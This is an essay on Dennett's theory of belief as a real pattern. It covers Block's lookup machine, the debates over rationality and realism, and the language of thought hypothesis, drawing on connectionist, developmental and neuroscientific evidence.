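The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on which dot will come next. Jones uses the bars in frame E and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. He is wrong only 5% of the time, but his rule is much more complicated. Brown might say his pattern is more real, and Jones could reply that he is getting just as rich with less work.

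By the formula above, describing the exceptions takes 823 bits for Jones and 258 for Brown. If Brown's rule takes 565 bits more to state than Jones's, their complete descriptions are equally long. If Jones's rule also takes fewer than 77 bits, both descriptions are shorter than the bit map, so both patterns are real.

Dennett then had Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they idealise her in different ways and so make some different predictions. Each is sometimes right, and neither can use these results to improve his interpretation. They might even disagree about whether Ella will take her own life. Dennett held that if she did, as Brown predicted, this would not prove Brown's interpretation better, since Jones might have been right just as often about other things. He accepted that a detailed enough study of her brain might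 have shown what was coming. But such a study would mean giving up the intentional stance, and both men had been ignoring those details in order to make predictions at all.

Dennett's view goes further than that of Donald Davidson, another American philosopher who connected belief with interpretation. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without contradiction. But Jones and Brown disagree, because they expect Ella to do different things. Dennett concluded that no deeper fact would settle which of them had described her real beliefs.

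His conclusion holds only if there is no better interpretation. In practice, someone who knew both records would look for the kinds of situation in which each man does well and combine the two interpretations, but Dennett stipulated that this fails. In *True Believers*, he wrote that the chance of wildly different interpretations of the same human being doing equally well was practically negligible. He cited John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, where a longer message makes it less likely that two unrelated solutions will both make sense.

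Dennett made a similar point about thermostats. We say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the same device connected to other equipment could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it a way to see people shivering, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, its internal states could sensibly be about hardly anything else. The woman's beliefs are likewise connected to so much of what she sees and does that it would be very hard to reinterpret them all as beliefs about something other than pharmacies and buses.

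Philosophers have recently applied Dennett's test to many other things, including tigers, selves and democracies. Critics have argued that it counts too many patterns as real. There are infinitely many ways to divide a set of data into pattern and noise, and if compression can't be used to identify which patterns correspond to something in the world, we may have to accept them all. Others question whether a simple model of a complex system is a compressed record of the system's behaviour. The neighbour's model of the woman is simple partly because it omits almost everything about how she moves, and leaving information out is different from compressing it.

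The length of a description also depends on the language used. In frame E, a language with a short word for "bars" might save a few bits where another would save none. The difference between any two general-purpose languages has a fixed upper limit, so it matters less as the data grow. It could be decisive for 900 dots, but it is much less worrying for everything a person does in a year. I therefore think the surplus of patterns is the more serious problem. Dennett's answer to it was largely practical. He thought that we choose among real patterns according to what we need to predict and how much effort we can put in.

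### Block's machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would be easy to interpret as a believer, although it hardly does anything we would call thinking. In Block's opinion, it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, because English has finitely many words. A huge team of programmers selects the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and stores them in the machine. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

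Block used the example to attack the idea that being able to converse sensibly is enough for intelligence, but the example is also a problem for Dennett's criterion. We could predict much of what the machine will type by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. If being predictable in this way is all it takes to have beliefs, the machine has them.

One might reply that nobody could build Block's machine. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which would give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. Dennett did not address Block in *True Believers*, but he made the related point that small additions to what a system can do tend to increase its internal complexity enormously. He inferred that the brain must represent things in some compact, extendable way. If so, any real system that we could predict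 as we predict people would have to work very differently from Block's machine.

Block had two answers to objections of this kind. First, a claim about what intelligence *is* would be false if an unintelligent machine with the right capacities were even logically possible. Second, anyone who adds that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion is setting a condition on its inner workings, and so accepts Block's conclusion that they matter. Both answers count against Dennett's criterion as he stated it, because he claimed that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer. They weaken it much less as a guide to which actual things have beliefs, since we are very unlikely ever to come across such a machine.

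*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had considered that the machine's behaviour might reveal this because it could not discuss anything that happened after its programmers had finished. He answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss recent events either.

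I find another of his examples more persuasive. A man plays two chess grandmasters at once, and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. We could predict his moves well by assuming that he wants to win and understands the positions. The pattern in his moves is real, but it comes from the grandmasters' understanding of chess. This suggests that predicting behaviour successfully can show that there is intelligence behind it without showing whose it is.

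### What unites the behaviour

Jonathan Bennett's "unity condition" allows talk of beliefs only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The condition also helps us decide which beliefs to attribute. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We can describe everything it does without mentioning belief. The creature would meet the condition if it got food in many situations, by many kinds of movement, and the situations had nothing in common except that it could do something to get food. Since animals make mistakes, Bennett also counted situations that merely resemble ones in which the creature could get food.

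He applied this to a monkey that gives a warning call. The monkey might want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it might only want them to climb a tree. To find out, we would look for occasions when the right response to a leopard is something other than climbing a tree. If the monkey calls then too, this is evidence that it wants them to believe a leopard is nearby.

Bennett thought Dennett already relied on something like this condition and should have stated it explicitly. For example, Dennett accepted that discovering a very simple mechanical explanation can count against an explanation in terms of beliefs. The condition also fits well with the test in *Real Patterns*, though Bennett did not put it in those terms. "It closes the switch below 65 degrees" is a short and complete description of a thermostat, so adding beliefs and desires compresses nothing. There is no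 comparably short list of stimuli and movements for the woman. But the condition doesn't exclude Block's machine, because its replies have little in common except that they are sensible answers to what someone has typed.

### Whether believers have to be rational

Stich had objected that people can have beliefs without being ideally rational. The American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore went further and denied that we need to assume rationality at all to predict people by their beliefs. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, they pointed out that everyone can predict that the Moon will look bigger to their friends when it is near the horizon. We know this from experience and don't have to ask whether it is rational. Similarly, without thinking about the delivery boy's reasons, we can predict that the newspaper will arrive tomorrow because he intends to deliver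 it and people usually do what they intend. Even if people drew an obvious conclusion from their beliefs only 87% of the time, knowing their beliefs would still help us predict what they do.

Dennett asked how anyone could discover a figure like 87%. Researchers would have to establish that people believe *p* and that they believe that if *p* then *q*, and separately find out whether they believe *q*. He imagined them using an enormous true-or-false questionnaire. Suppose the woman ticks "true" for "the pharmacy shuts at six" and for "if it shuts at six, it is shut at seven", but "false" for "it is shut at seven". We would naturally think she had misread something, and if she stuck to her answers, we would begin to doubt that she understood the sentences. Her third answer is therefore evidence about whether we were right to attribute the first two beliefs. Finding sentences written in her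 brain wouldn't solve this problem, because we would have to translate them, and to do that we would also have to assume that she believes the obvious consequences of her beliefs.

He also asked readers to imagine a psychological law with no rational basis, such as that everyone who wants to go to Paris thinks sweets are a better Valentine's present than flowers. He had never seen a plausible example of such a law. He thought the design stance would explain the Moon illusion.

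Dennett is right that we can't establish what people believe one belief at a time, but an apparent mistake doesn't always cast doubt on the attribution. When people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, an experimenter should check whether they took "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. If further questions rule this out, and their other answers make sense, the best interpretation is that they understood the question and got it wrong. So we have to assume people are rational enough for us to work out what they mean, and can then discover particular ways in which they are irrational.

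Fodor and Lepore also made an argument about the meaning of the word "belief". Suppose that by definition nobody has beliefs unless most of them are true and coherent. Then perhaps we have "shmeliefs" instead, which are exactly like beliefs except that no definition guarantees that they are mostly true. We might never notice the difference. They concluded that Dennett would have to show that shmeliefs are impossible, which a definition can't do.

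Dennett imagined someone trying to install the belief that snow is white in a person who has never heard of winter and can't tell snow from bubble gum. The patient might then say "snow is white", but Dennett denied that this amounts to believing it. The example makes a good case that a person needs some other beliefs about snow to have this one, but it doesn't show that most of a person's beliefs must be true or rational.

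### Realists, eliminativists and fictionalists

Fodor was a much stronger realist than Dennett. He held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we notice in people's behaviour also exists, more clearly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett compared this to how he had made frames A to F, where the program first drew perfect bars and then added noise. But he also made bars by scattering black dots so that they clustered around five positions, then repeatedly choosing a small vertical strip of three dots and giving all three the colour of the majority. This gradually produced fairly sharp bars, although no step specified where their edges should be. He used this to argue that a clear pattern in behaviour need not come from an equally clear pattern in the brain.

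The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland was at the other extreme. His eliminative materialism holds that there are no beliefs and that neuroscience will eventually provide better concepts. He agreed that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour remarkably well, but expected neuroscience to predict it so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs, except perhaps in everyday life. Dennett granted that a description of every nerve cell would predict things that the intentional stance misses, but doubted that it would be convenient enough to replace the stance. Richard Rorty denied that any kind of realism explains the stance's success. Dennett asked how Rorty would then distinguish it from astrology, whose followers also think they see patterns in events. He observed that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but never by betting on them.

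Fictionalists accept that talk of beliefs is useful, and perhaps indispensable, but deny that it is literally true. In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon defends the view that the idea of the mind as an inner world of representations is a useful fiction. Critics say that such a theory undermines itself, because making something up or pretending is itself a state of mind. Toon argues that fictionalists can avoid this problem. Another objection is that fictionalists have trouble explaining why false statements about people's beliefs lead to so many true predictions.

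In "Am I a Fictionalist?" (2022), Dennett described fictionalism as a temporary position that better frameworks would replace. His criterion suggests that someone could accept part of it, agreeing with Toon that there is no inner world of representations but still holding that the woman believes the pharmacy shuts at six. On Dennett's view, a pattern in what she does and would do makes this true. Bennett similarly suggested that statements of the form "she believes that *p*" might be perfectly sound even if the noun "belief" misleads us into looking for a thing it names.

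## Whether attributed concepts correspond to parts of the brain's machinery

The neighbour can predict what the woman does by crediting her with beliefs about the pharmacy and the bus. Something in her brain must account for this, but that doesn't establish that her brain contains a separate state for each belief, with one part for PHARMACY and another for BUS. At the end of *True Believers*, Dennett argued that people who find such separate states obvious are confusing two empirical claims. One is that belief talk captures an objective pattern in behaviour, which he thought nobody could seriously doubt. The other is that a roughly isomorphic pattern in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. Two patterns are isomorphic if their parts correspond one to one and stand in matching relations, as a wiring diagram matches the wiring. Dennett saw some reasons to believe the claim about the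 brain, but he did not find them overwhelming.

### A chess program with no rule about its queen

In the late 1970s, in a review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, Dennett gave an example of an attributed thought that predicts behavior without corresponding to any part of the machinery. The designer of a chess program had complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early".

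A chess program might score positions partly by counting the moves its pieces can make. The queen can't move at all at the start of the game, but in the centre of an empty board it has 27 possible moves, more than any other piece. Bringing the queen out will often raise the program's score, so the program will do this in game after game. The programmer who wrote the rule for counting moves may never have thought about when the queen should come out.

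Such a program has to keep track of where its queen is, so part of its machinery corresponds to the concept QUEEN, but nothing in it corresponds to EARLY. A single attributed belief can therefore contain one concept that has a counterpart in the machinery and another that doesn't, and we couldn't tell which was which by watching the program play.

Fodor accepted the example but thought it proved little. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he distinguished the rules a system follows from the representations it applies them to. A system can follow a rule without representing it. But a chess program chooses its move by going through possible positions, and Fodor argued that it must represent those explicitly. In the same way, the woman might have no inner sentence about her general dislike of being late. But if she thinks that it is twenty to six and concludes that she must take the bus, each of those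 thoughts has to be a representation, and the first has to cause the second. This restriction is reasonable, but it means that we can't infer an inner sentence just from a successful attribution. We would first need to know whether the belief was a step in her reasoning or a summary of how she tends to reason.

Jonathan Bennett was much more confident than Dennett that the inner pattern would be missing. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he did not find it credible that physiology would reveal anything common to an animal's many ways of getting food but absent from the rest of its behaviour. But physiologists might find such a common feature if the animal had an inner symbol for food that became active in every case, and it would take experiments to learn whether they do.

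### What the stance requires inside

If the intentional stance works on something as versatile as a person, that tells us something about the person's machinery. Dennett explained this by imagining improvements to a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so crediting it with even half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler is too generous. Strictly, we can say only that it believes something, A, is too F or too G, and that it does K if it wants A to be more F.

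The improved thermostat, which can see people shivering and buy its own fuel, needs a very different internal design. A device that detects only shivering might be fairly simple, but general-purpose vision requires vastly more complex machinery. Each belief-like state also has more possible causes and effects. The system might conclude that the room is cold from its thermometer, from seeing people huddle together, or from being told. It might then light the boiler, order fuel or check the windows for draughts.

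In such a system, the internal state and the surroundings constrain each other. Each state suits only a very specific environment, and if the environment changes, the system detects this and changes state. Someone could move a simple thermostat to a radically different world without its state changing. To do the same to a person, they would need something like Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet that matches ours down to the scuff marks on the neighbour's shoes, except that the liquid called "water" has a different chemical composition.

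Dennett thought that we first discover that the intentional stance works on a thing and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, rather than finding representations inside it and concluding that it has beliefs. In his view, only a state's role in regulating the behaviour of such a system could make it a representation. The woman must therefore have many internal states that vary with buses, clocks and opening hours and that affect one another in sensible ways.

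This requirement is demanding, but it leaves open what form the states take. Two improved thermostats might behave alike even though one uses a list of sentences about Canadian cities and the other uses connections adjusted by experience. Likewise, Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, cites Dennett's example of the belief that human beings have landed on the Moon, which is compatible with many different brain conditions, both between people and in the same person over time.

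### Dividing a calculation among simpler systems

The woman's sum shows how one of Dennett's teams of less clever subsystems might divide up a task. She adds thirty minutes to twenty to six and gets ten past six. One subsystem could add 40 and 30, and a second could check whether the total is at least 60. Since it is, a third could subtract 60 and move the hour from five to six. None of them needs any information about pharmacies. The subsystem that checks the total could consist of parts that each compare two digits, which a few switches can do.

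Each subsystem's job must also differ in kind from the ability it helps to explain. Saying that she adds times because she has a time-adding centre would just describe the ability again.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker renewed the objection that only people calculate and remember. They followed Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that we can say something sees or is blind only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. They called saying such things of a brain or its parts the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. As Balderas Rosas points out, Dennett then seems to face a dilemma. He commits the fallacy if he applies psychological words to parts of the brain, but he can't take the intentional stance towards them without doing so.

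Bennett and Hacker did allow scientists to use such words in a derivative, extended or figurative sense, or as technical terms that only look like the ordinary ones. That is enough to defend the analysis of the sum, where saying that a subsystem "checks" the total means that it produces one output for totals below 60 and another for the rest. The objection is still a useful warning about how to read brain research. If neuroscientists report that a group of cells "represents buses", they may mean only that the cells become more active when someone sees or thinks about a bus. It doesn't follow that the cells have the concept BUS, or that they are the part of the woman's thought that corresponds to the word.

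The subsystems may also not correspond to anything we would recognise as a belief or a concept. Dennett originally pictured them as a pyramid in which each level delegates to the one below, as a university provost delegates to deans and so on down to the teaching assistants. He later took from Douglas Hofstadter the idea that a large job can also get done in a much less orderly way, by organisers who put whoever turns up into any role that seems worth filling. Natural selection works this way, so an evolved brain might well have components with no single, well-defined function, each of which helps with reading clocks, judging distances and many other tasks.

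### The case for a language of thought

According to the language of thought hypothesis, the concepts we attribute to people correspond to parts of the brain's machinery. Each belief we use to predict someone's behavior corresponds to an internal state that has its own effects and divides into parts, much as the sentence expressing the belief divides into words. On this view, reasoning consists of physical operations on these states.

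Suppose the woman has to take a taxi or the bus and rules out the taxi because it costs too much. Her brain would contain something like TAXI OR BUS and then NOT TAXI. A mechanism that responds to the pattern "A or B; not A" could then produce BUS. It would need to detect only the arrangement of the symbols, so it would work equally well for tea and coffee. This would explain how a physical process can also be good reasoning. It would also mean that when she says she considered two options, eliminated one and took the other, she is describing the steps her brain took.

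Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn supported the hypothesis in 1988 with two features of thought. Thought is productive, because people can think indefinitely many new thoughts. It is also systematic, because the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. We don't meet people who can think that John loves Mary but cannot think that Mary loves John. We should expect both features if thoughts consist of parts that people can rearrange, but they would be surprising if each thought were an unstructured whole.

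Dennett's own argument started from the number of thoughts a person can have. Suppose someone can think about 1,000 people and 100 relations between them, such as being taller than or owing money to. She can then form 99.9 million thoughts about how one person is related to another, and if she can join any two of these with "and", she can form about 10¹⁶ more. Her brain couldn't have a separate state ready for each, but it could have 1,100 symbols and some rules for combining them. This combinatorial explosion led Dennett to infer that the brain represents things in some compact, extendable way. He summed up the argument in the question "what else could it be?", because human language was the only model of such a system that anyone had.

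Dennett therefore recommended the hypothesis as a research strategy and expected some version of it to prove correct, if very loose versions counted. In a footnote, he added that every such model so far had itself run into a combinatorial explosion. Storing sentences compactly does not solve the problem of using them. A system with a million stored sentences has about half a trillion pairs from which something might follow, and it has to find the few that matter.

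Representations other than sentences can also have the features that Fodor and Pylyshyn emphasised. A map with movable markers can show endless arrangements, and anyone who can use it to show the pharmacy north of the station can also use it to show the station north of the pharmacy. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defend the hypothesis in *The best game in town* (2023), but they accept that maps build complex representations out of simple ones, so they look for more specific evidence. Maps are much worse at representing some other thoughts, such as that the pharmacy is either in this street or the next.

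Large language models are now another possible answer to Dennett's question. They are finite neural networks that can interpret and produce endlessly many new sentences, although their designers do not build in a grammar or a stock of concepts. Training may lead them to develop something like symbols, but that has to be investigated and cannot be settled by asking what else there could be.

### One network and sixteen propositions

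Connectionist models, the predecessors of today's neural networks, were the main rival to the language of thought in the 1980s. They consist of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Each unit takes a numerical value that depends on the values of the units connected to it. A learning procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs.

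Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain connectionist networks, there are no beliefs. They claimed that in everyday psychology we assume beliefs are separate states that have meanings and that cause behaviour and other beliefs, an assumption they called propositional modularity. For example, we can understand how Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that a belief or desire can be active at some times and idle at others. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and could do either at the office. If she goes there, we assume there is a fact about which of these desires moved her, or whether both did.

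They then built a network in which it was hard to find anything of the sort. Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on ten true propositions, such as "dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false. But no part of it stored the information that dogs have fur. Every answer depended on many weights, each of which contributed to many answers.

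Network B learned the same sixteen propositions as Network A, plus "fish have eggs". An older kind of model stores each proposition at its own point in a web of labelled links, so the addition would be easy to locate. Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences was the extra belief. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the networks were trained separately, and networks that start from different random weights usually end up different throughout, even if they learn exactly the same things.

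A natural reply is that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network considers that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them, whereas a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. The belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. They agreed that dispositions last, but saw no way for one to take part in a particular inference while another did not.

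Their claim was conditional, and they took no position on whether human memory works like this. Some critics doubted that it could. Dennett and others objected that no one would be able to train such a network on even a few thousand propositions. Language models have since weakened that objection by answering questions about vastly more. Critics also pointed out that Henry can remember a single fact we tell him without the massive retraining that Network A would have needed.

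A better reply is that we don't assume as much about the brain as the argument requires. In *Two Contrasts* (1991), Dennett described everyday psychology as a craft, a skill at forming expectations about people, and distinguished it from people's theories about the craft. Someone can be very good at predicting others and have false ideas about why the predictions work. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* also defends a reading of everyday psychology on which connectionism does not threaten it. If Dennett is right about what beliefs are, Network A is a small example of one of his two claims holding without the other. We can list the propositions it accepts one at a time from the outside, although it does not store them separately.

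Alice is a harder case for Dennett. We can usually find out what moved someone by asking what she would have done if things had been different. But Alice would have gone to the office for the e-mails even if she hadn't wanted to see her assistant, so this test doesn't reveal which desire moved her. If she walked straight past her computer to the assistant's desk, that would be some evidence that she went to see the assistant. If nothing in her behaviour favours either desire, either something in her brain determines which one moved her or there is no fact about which did. Dennett could accept that there is no fact, but most people would find this much harder to believe about Alice than about someone who is deceiving himself.

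The network also shows that concepts and beliefs raise separate questions, because it received something like separate concepts even though it stored nothing like separate beliefs. Its builders coded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. The code for "dogs" was the same in "dogs have fur" as in "dogs have fins".

### Experiments on the form of concepts

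Quilty-Dunn and colleagues made the case for a language of thought from experiments, many of them on infants, animals and vision, where the influence of spoken language is smallest. They listed six properties and predicted that these would tend to occur together:

- Discrete constituents: one can delete "square" from "a pink square object" and leave the rest intact, whereas in a picture of a pink square the part that shows the colour also shows the shape.
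- Role-filler independence: JOHN is the same symbol whether John is the one who loves or the one whom Mary loves.
- Predicate–argument structure: the system applies a property to a thing, as in "John smokes", and the result is true or false.
- Logical operators, such as NOT, AND, OR and IF.
- Inferential promiscuity: the representations are available for automatic inferences that don't depend on natural language.
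- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general without specifying a shape or colour.

They didn't claim that a language of thought must have all six, or that the mind uses no other format. For example, people can rotate a shape in their minds, which is easier to explain with something like an image.

In one of the studies they relied on, by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, adults learned made-up words from examples. A "wudsy" might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers then tested how closely different computer models matched the way people learned. Models that only compared new objects with earlier examples did badly. Models that built every concept from a single logical operator did better, those with a full set including AND, OR and NOT did better still, and those that also had words like "all" and "some" did best.

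Other experiments test what people keep track of when they watch objects move. In one, a picture of an apple appears briefly in one of two boxes and disappears, and the boxes then move. People are quicker to identify the word "apple" if it appears in the box that held the picture. Words that are merely associated, like "bread" and "butter", show no such advantage. This suggests that the visual system attaches something as abstract as APPLE to the box. People also sometimes remember a feature correctly but assign it to the wrong object, which is easier to understand if features and objects are represented separately.

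The evidence on logic is more contentious. Many animals and two-year-olds can find a reward in one of two cups after seeing that the other is empty. But they needn't reason "A or B; not A; so B" to do this. They might think only that A may hold the reward and that B may hold it, then drop the thought about A. Mody and Carey therefore used four cups, hiding one sticker in the first pair and one in the second. After they show that one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while either cup in the other pair might. Children of two and a half fail this test, although three-year-olds and five-year-olds pass. A grey parrot called Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial, whereas guessing would have been right on a third of them.

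Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggested that the younger children can reason logically but can't keep track of four cups. On its own, this explanation would be too convenient, because one could explain away any failure that way. But they cited a study that offers some independent support. When adults worked out by elimination which object was in a cup, their pupils widened and their eyes darted to where the object was hidden. Twelve-month-old infants reacted the same way. Susan Carey, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, still doubts that infants use logic in these tasks.

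Adults also seem to draw logical conclusions when they aren't trying to. When asked whether "penguins fly" is believable, people take longer to reject it if it follows from premises they have just read, even when they are under time pressure or doing an extra memory task. In an experiment by Kurdi and Dunham, people read that a stranger called Ibbonif was trustworthy if they saw a green circle and malicious if they saw a purple pentagon. Their quick, unreflective reactions to Ibbonif depended on which shape then appeared. If they had merely associated the name with both words, those reactions should have been neutral.

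In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) replied that people are much worse at this kind of thinking than the hypothesis would lead us to expect. He and Lilia Rissman had asked people to sort non-linguistic material according to who was acting and who was being acted on. About 40% did not work out the principle in the time allowed. Those who did applied it more readily to typical agents, as if some agents were better examples than others. People's judgements have fuzzy boundaries even for ODD and EVEN. Children under five have great difficulty learning categories defined by very simple logical rules, and adults struggle with "one or the other but not both". Lupyan also noted that Piantadosi and his colleagues had said their results were not about children, and that Piantadosi later argued that people could learn AND and OR instead of starting with them.

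These results count against the idea that people do most of their everyday thinking with logical symbols. They count less against the more modest view that people have such symbols and use them in some tasks. Someone may represent agents perfectly well and still fail to notice that a task depends on who is acting. But a more modest hypothesis is also harder to test. Some critics object that the six properties are so loosely defined that they fit models of attention based on maps of colour and shape, which hardly anyone would call language-like. *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023) treats the hypothesis as a source of models that are "always wrong, sometimes useful", because the underlying mechanisms may only approximate what the models describe. Hartshorne and his co-authors accept language-like representations but think nobody can understand them in isolation from other kinds. The defenders'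 reply to their critics, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023), leaves many specific questions for the next decade of experiments.

### Quarters and pizzas

The philosopher Edouard Machery raised a different doubt in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). He argued that what psychologists call concepts are several kinds of thing with little in common. Some experiments indicate that people store a prototype, a summary of what typical members of a category are like, which would explain why they confirm faster that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. Others indicate that people store particular examples and compare new cases with them. In other experiments, people seem to rely on a small theory about the category. When the psychologist Lance Rips asked people about a round object whose size was halfway between a quarter and a pizza, they tended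 to find it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that coins have a fixed size.

Machery concluded that a person typically has at least three bodies of knowledge about a category, that different processes use them, and that psychologists should stop using the word "concept". If he is right, the neighbour's attribution of BUS to the woman covers a memory of particular buses, an impression of what buses are usually like and some understanding of timetables. A supporter of the language of thought could answer that a single symbol, BUS, connects all three, and that Machery has described the knowledge it connects. But the symbol would have to do something that this knowledge can't do by itself. It might, for example, let her combine BUS with NOT, which is hard to do with a set of remembered buses.

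### Evidence from the brain

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued against the view that people think in sentences of English, or whatever language they speak. A network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people produce or understand language. Some people whose strokes have destroyed much of this network can hardly speak or understand a sentence but can still add and subtract, solve logic problems and work out what someone else is thinking. Brain scans of healthy people also support their argument, because the language areas respond very little during such tasks.

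So the woman could probably have worked out that she needed the bus without using the language areas of her brain, even if she also heard the words in her mind. This is compatible with the language of thought hypothesis, whose supporters never claimed that the inner symbols were English. But the patients had spent decades speaking before their strokes, so the evidence doesn't show that people could have acquired these abilities without language. Lupyan suspects they may not have been able to.

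Other researchers have looked directly for the parts of a thought in the brain. Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene (2015), in *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, scanned people while they read sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". They found neighbouring areas whose activity carried information about who acted and who was acted on. This is roughly what we would expect from role-filler independence. But people were reading sentences, so the areas might reflect the structure of language rather than of thought in general.

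*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Sina Tafazoli, Timothy Buschman and colleagues, 2025), a study of monkeys, avoids that problem. The researchers trained monkeys to switch between three tasks. Two required judging an object's colour, and the other its shape. The monkeys answered by moving their eyes, and two of the tasks used the same pair of eye movements. The researchers found that the brain used the same code for colour in both colour tasks, and the same code for the eye movements in the tasks that shared them. The monkeys performed each task by linking the relevant codes.

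These codes are patterns across many cells, and different codes can involve the same cells. For example, two cells might both fire faster for red than for green. One of them might also speed up when the eyes are about to move left, while the other slows down by the same amount. Adding their rates gives the colour, and subtracting one from the other gives the movement. The information about colour is still separate from the information about movement, even though each cell carries both.

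This matters for the argument about Network A because Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden code that kept the propositions separate. They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely. The monkeys' brains do keep some things separate even though the information is spread over many cells. But colours and eye movements are much simpler than propositions, and the monkeys had practised these tasks extensively. Brain activity can also contain information that researchers can read but the brain doesn't use. To show that such a code is part of how an animal thinks, researchers would have to alter the activity that carries one piece of information, leave the rest alone, and see whether the animal's choices change as expected if it uses the code.

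## Dennett's account of how people know their own thinking

The neighbour works out what the woman believes from her situation. Dennett held that people also take the intentional stance toward themselves, even though the woman doesn't seem to work out her own thoughts this way when she says what she is thinking. Over about forty years, he also tried to explain how a brain with no observer inside it could produce reports of its own thinking.

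### Treating oneself as a rational agent

Dennett thought that even Nozick's Martians, who might fail to recognise human beings as believers, would need the concepts of belief and desire. His reason was that beings that observe, theorise, predict and communicate view themselves as intentional systems. He couldn't see what would lead us to call beings intelligent if they had no use for any of these activities.

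People can take other stances toward themselves. Someone who works out whether a ladder will hold her before climbing it is taking the physical stance toward her own body. Dennett argued that she can't take only that stance. Suppose she had a complete physical description of her brain and calculated from it that she would buy a return ticket. Before relying on the result, she would have to consider whether she had read the figures correctly and whether her conclusion followed from them. In doing so, she would be treating herself as someone who has evidence and ought to believe what it supports. Dennett credited the philosopher Stuart Hampshire with a similar point about other people, whom we must treat as believers if we want to learn what they know.

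This argument is convincing when applied to anyone who checks her own reasoning or defends it to others, but less so when applied to every creature that observes and predicts. A cat waiting at a mouse hole expects the mouse to come out, but there is no obvious reason the cat must also have a view about its own expectations.

The argument also leaves open how people find out what they themselves believe. In *I've Been Thinking by Daniel Dennett* (2024), a review of Dennett's memoir, O'Grady writes that Dennett thought we learn about ourselves by hearing what we say, just as we learn about others by hearing what they say. On this view, we seem to know our own beliefs better only because we are always around ourselves. Ryle had said much the same about the lazy pupil. But the woman can tell her friend what she is thinking before she has said or done anything that would reveal it, so Dennett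 also needed an account of what happens inside her.

### Who interprets the interpreter?

The self-applied stance seems to lead to a regress. The neighbour can take the intentional stance toward the woman only if the neighbour already has beliefs. If the neighbour has beliefs only because somebody else interprets the neighbour, that person needs an interpreter too, and so on without end. The woman can't stop the regress by interpreting herself, because she would need beliefs to do that.

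Dennett's criterion requires only that a believer be interpretable, whereas this objection assumes that a belief exists only once somebody has attributed it. Sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. Similarly, a castaway who has lived alone since childhood believes that there are fish in the lagoon if the interpretation that would best predict her behaviour includes that belief. Dennett wrote that where there are intelligent beings, the patterns are there to describe "whether or not we care to see them".

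Byrne's *Interpretivism* explains an idea it finds in Dennett and Davidson by imagining an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human who can discover exactly what someone believes and desires. The interpreter doesn't have to exist. The idea depends on what one would conclude under ideal conditions, and philosophers have to decide which conditions count. Suppose the woman has a thought in a dream and never mentions it. Nothing she does may reveal it, but if someone had woken her, she might have described it. An interpretationist can say that this is enough for her to be interpretable as having had the thought. The same reply covers a step in her waking reasoning that had no effect on what she did. It makes the truth about such thoughts depend heavily on what she would have reported.

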